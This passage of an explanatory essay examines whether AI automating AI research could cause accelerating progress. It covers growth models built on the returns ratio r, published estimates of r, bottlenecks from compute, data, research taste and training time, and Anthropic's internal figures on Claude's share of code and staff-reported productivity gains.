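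More labour raises the growth rate but past success lowers it, so with a fixed workforce, progress slows if β is above zero. Growth stays steady only if the workforce grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, in which case A grows λ/β times as fast as L. That ratio is r, so researchers can estimate r from historical data by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast its workforce grew.

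Jones's theory already included a feedback loop. He suggested that better technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially, and that the larger population then kept technology growing. AI could replace this slow loop with a much faster one.

### When AI supplies the labour

After full automation, the research workforce consists of copies of an AI system. The number of copies depends on how much compute the company has and how efficiently the system uses it, so Ord sets L equal to C × A, where C is compute. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

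dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and, after dividing by A again:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Suppose compute stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer. λ exceeds β exactly when λ/β exceeds 1, which is where the threshold for r comes from.

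Here r always means the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A, which is 1+λ−β. The threshold is 1 in both cases, but the values differ. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the same threshold without algebra in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They imagine a data centre that can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

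If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the pair finish in a month and a half, and if the work needed keeps rising by half each time, the doublings keep getting shorter. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but the doublings speed up only when each takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

### Two worked cases

Suppose AI takes over all the research when algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year. If that pace held, efficiency would double every 7.6 months. The exponents in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

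| | Accelerating case | Fading case |
|---|---|---|
| λ and β | 0.75 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.5 |
| r (λ/β) | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Ord's exponent (1+λ−β) | 1.25 | 0.9 |
| First four doublings, in months | 7.0, 5.8, 4.9, 4.1 | 7.8, 8.4, 9.0, 9.7 |
| Total gain after one, two and three years | 3.6-fold, 24-fold, about 1,000-fold | 2.8-fold, 7.3-fold, 17-fold |
| Asymptote | After about 44 months | None |

The accelerating and fading cases are hard to tell apart at first. After a year, the gain is 3.6-fold in the accelerating case and 2.8-fold in the fading one, and today's estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than that. By the third year, the difference is clear. Even the fading case yields a 17-fold gain in three years, compared with 27-fold at a constant pace, so an r below 1 would not mean that progress had stopped.

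In the accelerating case, each doubling takes about 84% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into about 44 months, at which point the model predicts infinite efficiency (a vertical asymptote). Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He compares it with exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well and then fails when the process reaches some limit. The asymptote is therefore best read as a date by which the model must have stopped working. Most of the acceleration comes late, since the pace takes about 39 of the 44 months to reach ten times its starting level.

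This model partly supports Yudkowsky's claim that a process applied to itself should either stall or explode. Steady exponential growth requires λ and β to be exactly equal, a condition economists call a knife-edge. But the model also supports the objection from readers that growth can come at any rate. If λ and β are close, growth changes pace so slowly that it could look steady for years. Eth and Davidson add that people might hold progress near the knife-edge by tightening restrictions when it seems too fast and loosening them when it seems too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

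Whether growth reaches an asymptote also depends on the form of the equation. Jones's model raises A to a power, and any power above 1 makes A infinite in finite time. In a different case that Ord gives, each AI researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from each other. Growth is then faster than exponential but never reaches an asymptote. He thinks this case is fragile in the continuous model, because any duplication of effort or increase in the difficulty of finding ideas could easily prevent such growth. However, he finds that the generation time of a real loop makes it much more likely.

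### The argument for a software explosion

Eth and Davidson use this model to argue that AI could improve explosively through better software alone, with a fixed amount of hardware. Their argument has two steps, a jump in the workforce and then a feedback loop.

The jump happens because training a frontier model takes much more computing power than running it. According to their 2025 estimates, the chips used to train a model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, rising to many millions within a few years. They put the current doubling time for software efficiency at about six months and guess that so much extra labour might cut it to a month or two. The two worked cases above leave out this jump and start from the pace human researchers had already reached.

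The jump could matter even if the loop then fades. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is perhaps similar to the yearly improvement in the best AI systems today, including gains from more and better chips. If r were 3, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

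No such acceleration could last forever, because r must fall to zero as software approaches the best possible use of its hardware. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think this limit lies just above human ability. Humans were the first species on Earth able to do science, but that doesn't mean they are as intelligent as a species could be. The first AI systems able to do all AI research will also probably need far more computation in training than a human brain uses before adulthood, so there should be room to improve. These are good reasons to think the limit is high, but they are weaker evidence about r, which could drop below 1 long before software got near the limit.

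The two conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't prevent it. Davidson's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gives a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten years of progress. These are guesses informed by a model, and they depend on estimates of r.

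### Estimates from past research

In one of their own calculations, Eth and Davidson estimate r using an analysis of many kinds of computer algorithm, most of them unrelated to AI. The analysis found that the typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Over several decades, the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson advise readers to treat this estimate with special caution, since few of those people were working on the algorithms analyzed.

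Eth and Davidson's better estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, and rely on a statistical method that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) describe in *Estimating Idea Production*. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in a field, and efficiency mainly by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The central value for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central values elsewhere were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common way of solving planning problems), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider these four figures less relevant to frontier AI than the one for computer vision.

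They then adjust these figures by judgement. The estimates omit improvements made after a model's main training run, which might double r, and new capabilities, which might double it again. Their best guess is then roughly 1 to 4. However, all these fields had growing supplies of computing power as they improved. To allow for fixed hardware, they lower the guess to somewhere between 0.5 and 2. This final range includes both a loop that fades quickly and one that explodes, and it depends about as much on these adjustments as on the data.

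In late 2025 Epoch AI published *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill give estimates for three fields of AI research. They measured research effort by the number of published papers, since productive researchers publish more. Their central values for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% credible interval for language models, the range that should contain the true value with 90% probability, runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

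These are not independent findings that r is above 1. Ho also worked on the 2024 method, Eth and Davidson rely heavily on the earlier estimates, and Ho and Whitfill apply the same method to similar data. An error in the method would probably affect all of them in the same way.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using a measure of research effort that includes compute. At OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, spending on compute grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year and staff by about 2.3, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. Their best guess is that compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort. If staff account for the rest, effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, and r is about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues similarly estimate r at about 1, assuming that research effort, including experimental compute, tripled each year, as efficiency did.

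So the higher estimates mostly come from counting only people or papers, and the estimates near 1 from counting compute as well. Counting only people attributes to them the gains that extra chips made possible. This weakens the case for an explosion, since the loop would have to speed up without those extra chips.

### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

In a 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, turn Ho and Whitfill's estimates into a forecast. They find that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

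They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace. The nine doublings then take about 17 months in total.

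The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the sudden growth in the workforce that automation might bring. But it also makes strong assumptions. It holds r constant while efficiency improves more than 500-fold, and it sets aside compute limits, although the 700-fold improvement since GPT-2 took seven years in which compute grew enormously.

The starting pace matters too. If efficiency were only tripling each year, the same sum would give about 29 months instead of 17.

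The ratio r = λ/β determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference λ−β. Ho and Whitfill warn that their data cannot determine the two exponents separately, and they hope only that the ratio is reasonably sound. They call a λ above 1 unrealistic, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of improvement. Duplicated effort should make λ less than 1, and Ord's statement of the model does not allow it to exceed 1. With the same r, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the forecast more than its date, and it supports the direction only to a limited degree, because two of the three credible intervals for r extend below 1.

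### Why past returns may not carry over

The most serious doubt is about compute, which grew rapidly throughout the period the estimates cover. Some discoveries bring large gains only at large scale. Chan and colleagues mention the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings fairly small gains unless training compute is high. Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers may have found a new set of easy improvements each time bigger computers became available. On fixed hardware that supply would end, and ideas would get harder to find faster than the historical record indicates. Under one common assumption about how labour and compute combine, Ho and Whitfill calculate that a fixed supply of compute would cut every estimate of r by a factor of three, to below 1. It is uncertain whether that assumption holds. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the main attempt to find out in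 *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the attempt as inconclusive.

The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute it takes to run a trained model, but most studies measure how much compute it takes to train one. More efficient training does not by itself increase the number of researchers, though it lets a company train a more capable model with the same chips. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which they call "potentially questionable".

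The model also captures the quantity of AI labour more than its quality. Ord says it describes an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows but their ability stays the same. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve very little. If one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, gains in capability could make the true r higher than the estimates. But r would be lower if output were measured by intelligence, which has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency.

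Research effort is also hard to count. Language models use "residual connections", shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers, and the idea came largely from work on computer vision. A count of papers on language excludes that work, and a count of one company's staff excludes the university research it learns from. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r. The measure of output is crude too. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant, although the arrival of models that reason at length may have increased it.

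Jones designed his model for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. An explosion would multiply the research workforce many times in a few years. The model places no limit on how much research can happen at once, so a large enough workforce would produce unlimited progress almost immediately. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current state of the software limits how much a larger workforce can add, but its parameters are harder to estimate. Ho and Whitfill think studies of past data have already yielded most of what they can. They would prefer experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each discovers.

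## What could slow the loop: compute, data, human judgement and training time

The estimates of r measure how much progress research effort produces, but not whether a company full of AI researchers could supply that effort. Besides labour, that effort requires chips for experiments, data to train on, and time for each new model to finish training, and it may still need people for some of the work. If any of these stays scarce while AI labour multiplies, the loop could slow down even though the estimated r is above 1.

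### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to test most new AI ideas in experiments, which use chips. How much this holds back a large AI workforce depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if extra researchers can make up for missing chips, for example by choosing experiments better or learning more from small ones, and complements if extra researchers are of little use without extra chips.

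Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, compute stays fixed, and AI multiplies the amount of labour by 100. If σ is 2, total research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 1, it rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it roughly doubles, and no amount of labour would take it past double. If σ is 0, the extra labour adds nothing.

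So research effort has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1. Whitfill and Wu show that AI labour could then cause explosive growth on fixed hardware only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced, which they think is implausible. In that case, a fixed team of people could cause explosive growth too. If σ is above 1, explosive growth requires r to exceed 1, the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research effort. With a labour share of one-third, that threshold is 3, which matches Ho and Whitfill's calculation that fixed compute could cut the effective r by a factor of three.

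To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data covering 2014 to 2024 from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They looked at how each company's research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with a rise of more than 1% in research compute per employee, σ is above 1.

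They estimated σ in two ways. Using raw compute, they got 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. They then used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its frontier models, calculated by dividing its research compute by its training compute, and got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

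The same data can support opposite answers because the price of compute fell while the cost of a frontier-scale experiment rose. Companies bought so much more compute as it got cheaper that staff became a smaller share of their spending. Measured in raw compute, this looks like companies replacing staff with chips because chips had become relatively cheap. But training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Measured in experiments, companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as these became more expensive relative to staff, as buyers do when they have no good alternative.

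The result therefore depends on whether experiments must grow with frontier training runs. If tests on small models reliably predict what will work on large ones, raw compute is the better measure and a larger workforce can manage with the chips it has. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases and may get better at it, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed advantage like this doesn't remove the ceiling. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as their numbers grew.

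Neither estimate of σ is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The estimate that OpenAI spent only a tenth of its research and development compute on final training runs that year implies a very different split. A constant error would cancel out, but if the true ratio changed over time, the estimates would be wrong, especially the second. The first estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. And if raw compute were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs should have made little difference.

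Evidence on algorithms gives another reason to doubt that software could keep improving rapidly on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability levels off once compute stops growing, no matter how good the algorithms become. But researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because their employers kept buying larger ones. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have more reason to look for methods that suit those chips, and nobody knows how many such methods remain undiscovered.

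Compute need not stay fixed, since AI companies already use better models to earn more money and buy more chips. But that loop depends on chip factories, power grids and local politics. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. New hardware could therefore sustain a take-off that lasts years, but it would arrive too late to contribute much to one that lasts months.

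### Data and quick checks

AI models have learned mainly from internet text and from examples written by people. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system better than they are.

In code and mathematics, reinforcement learning gets round both problems, because a computer can check a model's attempts against a set of tests. This needs no human examples and can run millions of times. In biology, by contrast, learning whether a drug works means making it, giving it to cells, animals or patients, and waiting. The results are slow, expensive and often noisy, and Anthropic concedes that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

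AI research is mostly like coding, in that an agent can change a training program, run it, and measure whether the new version learns faster. A shortage of data might therefore hold AI back in medicine or business strategy but do little to slow AI research. But some questions in AI research are also slow to answer. Checking whether a new architecture will still be better at a hundred times the size is much harder than checking whether a model now runs faster on the same chip.

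Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. They also cite an analysis by Ho and others suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, so data need not become a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between filtering bad text out of the pretraining data, which looks like a one-time gain, and building new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which could continue and which AI could help with. It is unclear whether AI can build good practice tasks in subjects that have no answer key. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would be enough in those subjects with current architectures and training methods.

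### Tasks that AI cannot do

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work of AI research and does it 100 times faster than people did. A job that used to take 100 days now needs 0.9 days for the automated part and 10 days for the rest, so the whole job is about 9 times faster. If the automated part took no time at all, it would be only 10 times faster. In general,

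overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Once s is large, almost all further gains come from raising p. At the same 100-fold speed, automating 99% of the work instead of 90% raises the overall speed-up from 9 to 50.

Anthropic has already run into this limit. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human code review became a bottleneck. Staff working with Claude also came up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company could pursue. A company can automate the bottleneck too, and at Anthropic a version of Claude now checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws. Each such step raises p, until the only work left is what AI can't do or people are unwilling to hand over.

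Amdahl's law assumes that the parts of a job come in fixed proportions, so extra work on one part can't make up for too little of another. Real research is more flexible. For instance, a team short of experienced reviewers could run many more automatic tests to give the reviewers less to do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this by applying an elasticity of substitution (σ) to research tasks. With 90% of tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, research could run at most 10 times faster if σ is 0, which is Amdahl's case. The limit is about 370 times at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, and more than 700,000 times at 0.83, the top of his range. He takes the central value from an economic model of AI automation, not from observing AI researchers, so this limit is close to unknown.

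Tadepalli's main result is that the loop can accelerate without full automation. In his model, people always keep some of the tasks, but their share can shrink quickly enough for progress to speed up. For that to happen, AI has to take on new tasks fast enough and also become cheaper to run fast enough. If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks left to people limit progress, while taking on more tasks without getting cheaper spreads the same stock of chips over more work, leaving less computing power for each task.

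He tests the first condition using the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. For the second condition, he relies mainly on how quickly the compute needed to run a model at a fixed test score has fallen. He expresses both results as returns, with a threshold of 1, as for r. His central estimates are 3.45 for taking on new tasks and 1.07 for reducing the compute needed to run a model, but the plausible range for each extends well below 1.

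Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations only sample the range of published estimates. Gains in running efficiency are the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations, so on these figures slow efficiency gains are more likely to stop the loop than hard-to-automate tasks. The calculation leaves out compute for experiments and training, and a shortage of that compute might stop the loop first.

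It also assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its length, and that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. These assumptions fit debugging better than judgement. An experienced researcher may take only ten minutes to decide that a project isn't worth a year of work, but that doesn't make the decision easy to automate.

### Research taste

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Anthropic says people still have the advantage in this area, and acknowledges the objection that this remaining human work may matter most. If so, Claude could do nearly all the work by volume and still be unable to drive progress by itself.

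Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. The exceptions it cites, the transformer and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each input), arrived years apart. Between them, it says, researchers mostly made something bigger, saw what broke, fixed it and tried again, and Claude is now good at this work. On this view, the pace of research depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets results.

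Anthropic then considers what would happen if Claude never acquired good taste. People would spend their time setting directions, which is a small fraction of the work, and each would steer much more work than before. Anthropic calls this "compounding acceleration", but the argument supports only a faster pace, not one that keeps increasing. If setting directions were 5% of the work and AI never helped with it, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at 20 times. That would be an enormous change, but better models would add little as the company neared the cap.

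The more ambitious reply is that taste may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. Anthropic's own tests of research judgement show improvement, though on narrow decisions within a project. The essay calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce the ability to choose the projects themselves. One reason for doubt is that reinforcement learning works best when someone can quickly score an answer, and nobody can quickly score the choice of a research problem, which may take years to pay off.

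Critics also doubt that more researchers can replace insight. Tadepalli points out that in the standard growth model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new architectures and training methods come from insights that build on one another in sequence, so running more copies of an AI doesn't produce them any sooner. But it accepts that an AI thinking 100 times faster than a person could do a year of such thinking in a few days. The objection therefore weakens estimates based on how many AI researchers a company can run much more than estimates based on how fast they think. A faster AI would still have to wait for experiments between insights.

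Anthropic is probably right that most of the work is incremental, but progress could still depend largely on rare ideas. Incremental work improves a design that someone first had to think of. If AI did that work ten times faster, it could also run out of improvements to the current design ten times sooner, and the company would then spend more time waiting for the next big idea. We can't tell from past progress how long that wait would be, because people were always doing both kinds of work at once.

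### How long each cycle takes

Even an AI with excellent research taste and plenty of chips would have to wait for its successor to finish training. The growth model behind r leaves out this delay. It assumes that each improvement can immediately be used to make the next, so any r above 1 leads to infinite capability in a finite time. Ord instead models progress as a series of separate cycles. Each cycle takes some amount of time, called the generation time, and adds some capability, which becomes useful only when the cycle ends.

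He then proves that capability reaches a vertical asymptote only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times of all the cycles, however many there are, add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the cycles add up to more than any finite amount.

Each cycle adds only a finite gain, so capability can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many cycles finish before it. Cycle times must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough for their total to stay finite. Cycles of 1 year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on have a total that grows without limit, but if the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is two years. Larger gains can't make up for cycle times that shrink too slowly, but if the times shrink fast enough, even small and diminishing gains can be sufficient.

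Ord's example of a loop that meets both conditions comes from Solomonoff's 1985 paper. Suppose AI takes over the work of doubling computer speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs on computers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which point computers would be infinitely fast.

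The table compares this timetable with two loops whose cycle always takes three months. In one, each cycle doubles capability. In the other, the first cycle raises capability by 10%, the second by 20%, the third by 30% and so on. The gains in these two loops are invented for illustration.

| Time elapsed | Solomonoff's shrinking cycle | Three-month cycle, doubling each time | Three-month cycle, growing gains |
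|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | No gain yet | 16-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 2 years | 2-fold | 256-fold | 18-fold |
| 3 years | 4-fold | 4,096-fold | 310-fold |
| 3.5 years | 8-fold | 16,384-fold | About 1,700-fold |
| 4 years | Infinite | 65,536-fold | About 11,000-fold |

Solomonoff's loop is behind the other two until the last few hours of the fourth year. It overtakes the doubling loop about half an hour before the year ends, when each new generation of computers would have to arrive in under half an hour. No chip factory could work that fast, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that any loop's generation time could get arbitrarily close to zero.

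Growth can still be faster than exponential when each cycle takes a fixed amount of time. The loop with growing gains multiplies capability by 2.4 in its first year, 7 in its second, 18 in its third and 36 in its fourth, but capability remains finite at every date. Ord regards this as the default form of explosive growth once a model includes delays, and he considers the asymptote a special case that is hard to reach.

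Ord also describes how a take-off might run if generation times fell to a minimum. Progress would start out exponential at the pace human researchers set, and the growth rate would rise as AI shortened generation times. Once they reached the minimum, growth might become exponential again at a much higher rate, then level off as AI approached some limit on its abilities. The loop could still be fast and dangerous without acceleration. Ord notes that if AI made everything ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress without any change in the shape of the curve.

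In practice, the minimum depends largely on training runs, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. They suggest two ways to reduce the delay. A company could keep improving the same model through post-training, without repeating pretraining, or it could use more efficient methods to reach a given level of capability with less training. They don't know how much either would help. A company that triples its training efficiency can train an equally capable model in a third of the time or a better one in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both.

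The delay also matters for Chan and colleagues' own forecast that AI progress could become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. The last of the nine doublings in that calculation would take about 16 days. If training runs still took three months, the forecast could hold only if most improvements reached the AIs doing the research through post-training or better software, or if each new model brought several doublings' worth of improvement at once. Both are possible, but a calculation based on r alone doesn't account for training time.

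### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

These limits won't all take effect at the same time or apply equally to every part of AI development. Because of this unevenness, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" that end when the parts AI can't yet improve hold back the rest.

A spurt can also end because the part that AI is improving has little room left to improve. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic calculation on a chip. If a company's kernels already use 50% of what the chip can do, perfect kernels would only double their speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have much more room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making finished models cheaper to run, and least where it takes many, such as designing architectures. A company's efficiency could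 therefore improve very quickly for several months while its AI made no progress on the part that would soon limit overall progress.

In a related model, Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare research to picking apples. AI can quickly pick every apple up to a certain height, but it can't pick the higher ones until a better system is released. This account predicts a burst of discoveries after each release, so such a burst would be poor evidence that progress had become self-sustaining.

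Progress could also be uneven across abilities, since the loop needs AI to be good at improving algorithms but not at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues think that a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term in "narrow" abilities than in the "broad" ones that matter for the wider economy. AI could then solve old problems in mathematics while improving slowly at work that is harder to check.

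How far broad abilities fall behind depends on how much they improve with each gain in algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that this improvement stays roughly constant, because scores on a general index of AI capability have risen by a nearly constant amount each time training compute has grown by a given factor. If so, faster algorithmic progress would also speed up progress in broader abilities. But the index is built from benchmarks, which favour tasks that someone can score, so it may leave out the abilities that would lag.

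Ord has a similar worry about time horizons. A model's time horizon could in principle become infinite, but this would mean only that the model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It might still be bad at learning from experience or at having original ideas. Time horizons could therefore rise sharply without an equally large change in general intelligence.

Progress in one narrow area might still spread to others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores could discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data is scarce. Anthropic is more confident, and expects AI that can automate AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science. But it also expects most people to feel the change only as fast as the parts that remain slow allow, even if AI research itself "runs at the speed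 of compute".

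## What Anthropic has measured inside the company

*When AI builds itself* supports Anthropic's expectations with figures from inside the company. Nearly all of them concern how much AI development work Claude does, or how well Claude does it. They are evidence about whether AI is taking over AI research, but they can't show by themselves that progress will keep getting faster, because they include no estimate of r or of how long each model takes to produce its successor.

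Outsiders have little to check the figures against. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Anthropic chose which measurements to publish in June 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares. It attached caveats to most of them, several in footnotes, and some of these caveats matter as much as the figures themselves.

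### Code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared production codebase in May 2026, measured by the share of merged lines that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. That share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs.

Claude's true share of the code is probably above 80%. Anthropic's attribution misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include files that other software generated. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

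The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of its share of the work, though. An engineer might describe a feature in a paragraph, read the thousand lines that Claude returns, and send them back twice, doing a good part of the job without writing any code. One Anthropic employee said in May that they had not written any code themselves for about five months, but that doesn't show how much of the thinking had moved to Claude.

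Anthropic also counts how many lines each engineer merges per day. That number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of just suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. (The essay's opening compares the same eightfold figure with 2021 to 2025, which can't be quite the same comparison, because output was already rising in 2025.)

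Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. The company doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one reason to pad the count, but Claude may write longer code than a person for the same job. The timing of the rise is better evidence than its size, because output was flat for four years and then turned upwards twice, both times when the tools changed.

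Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. But Anthropic had put the job off and might never have spent an engineer's time on it, so the fixes were probably worth less to the company than four years of salary.

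Anthropic judges code quality mainly by what its staff think. They don't fully agree, but many believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. The company also tested its automated Claude reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms. Another employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing, a problem that a count of merged lines doesn't measure.

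### What researchers say they gain

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams about their uplift from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that staff could use before outsiders. Uplift is a researcher's output with AI divided by their output without it. Employees estimated it only for the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which excludes jobs like the 800 fixes. The median answer was about 4.

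Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the exact question, and earlier research by METR shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The question is also hard to answer well because respondents have to imagine how a project would have gone without tools they may have used every day for a year. Anthropic still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

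METR (2026) objected strongly to an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report. It found problems with the survey's sample size and with the coarseness and framing of the questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. A sample of 130 people is reasonable for a poll of one company's research teams, but a larger sample doesn't correct a bias that most respondents share.

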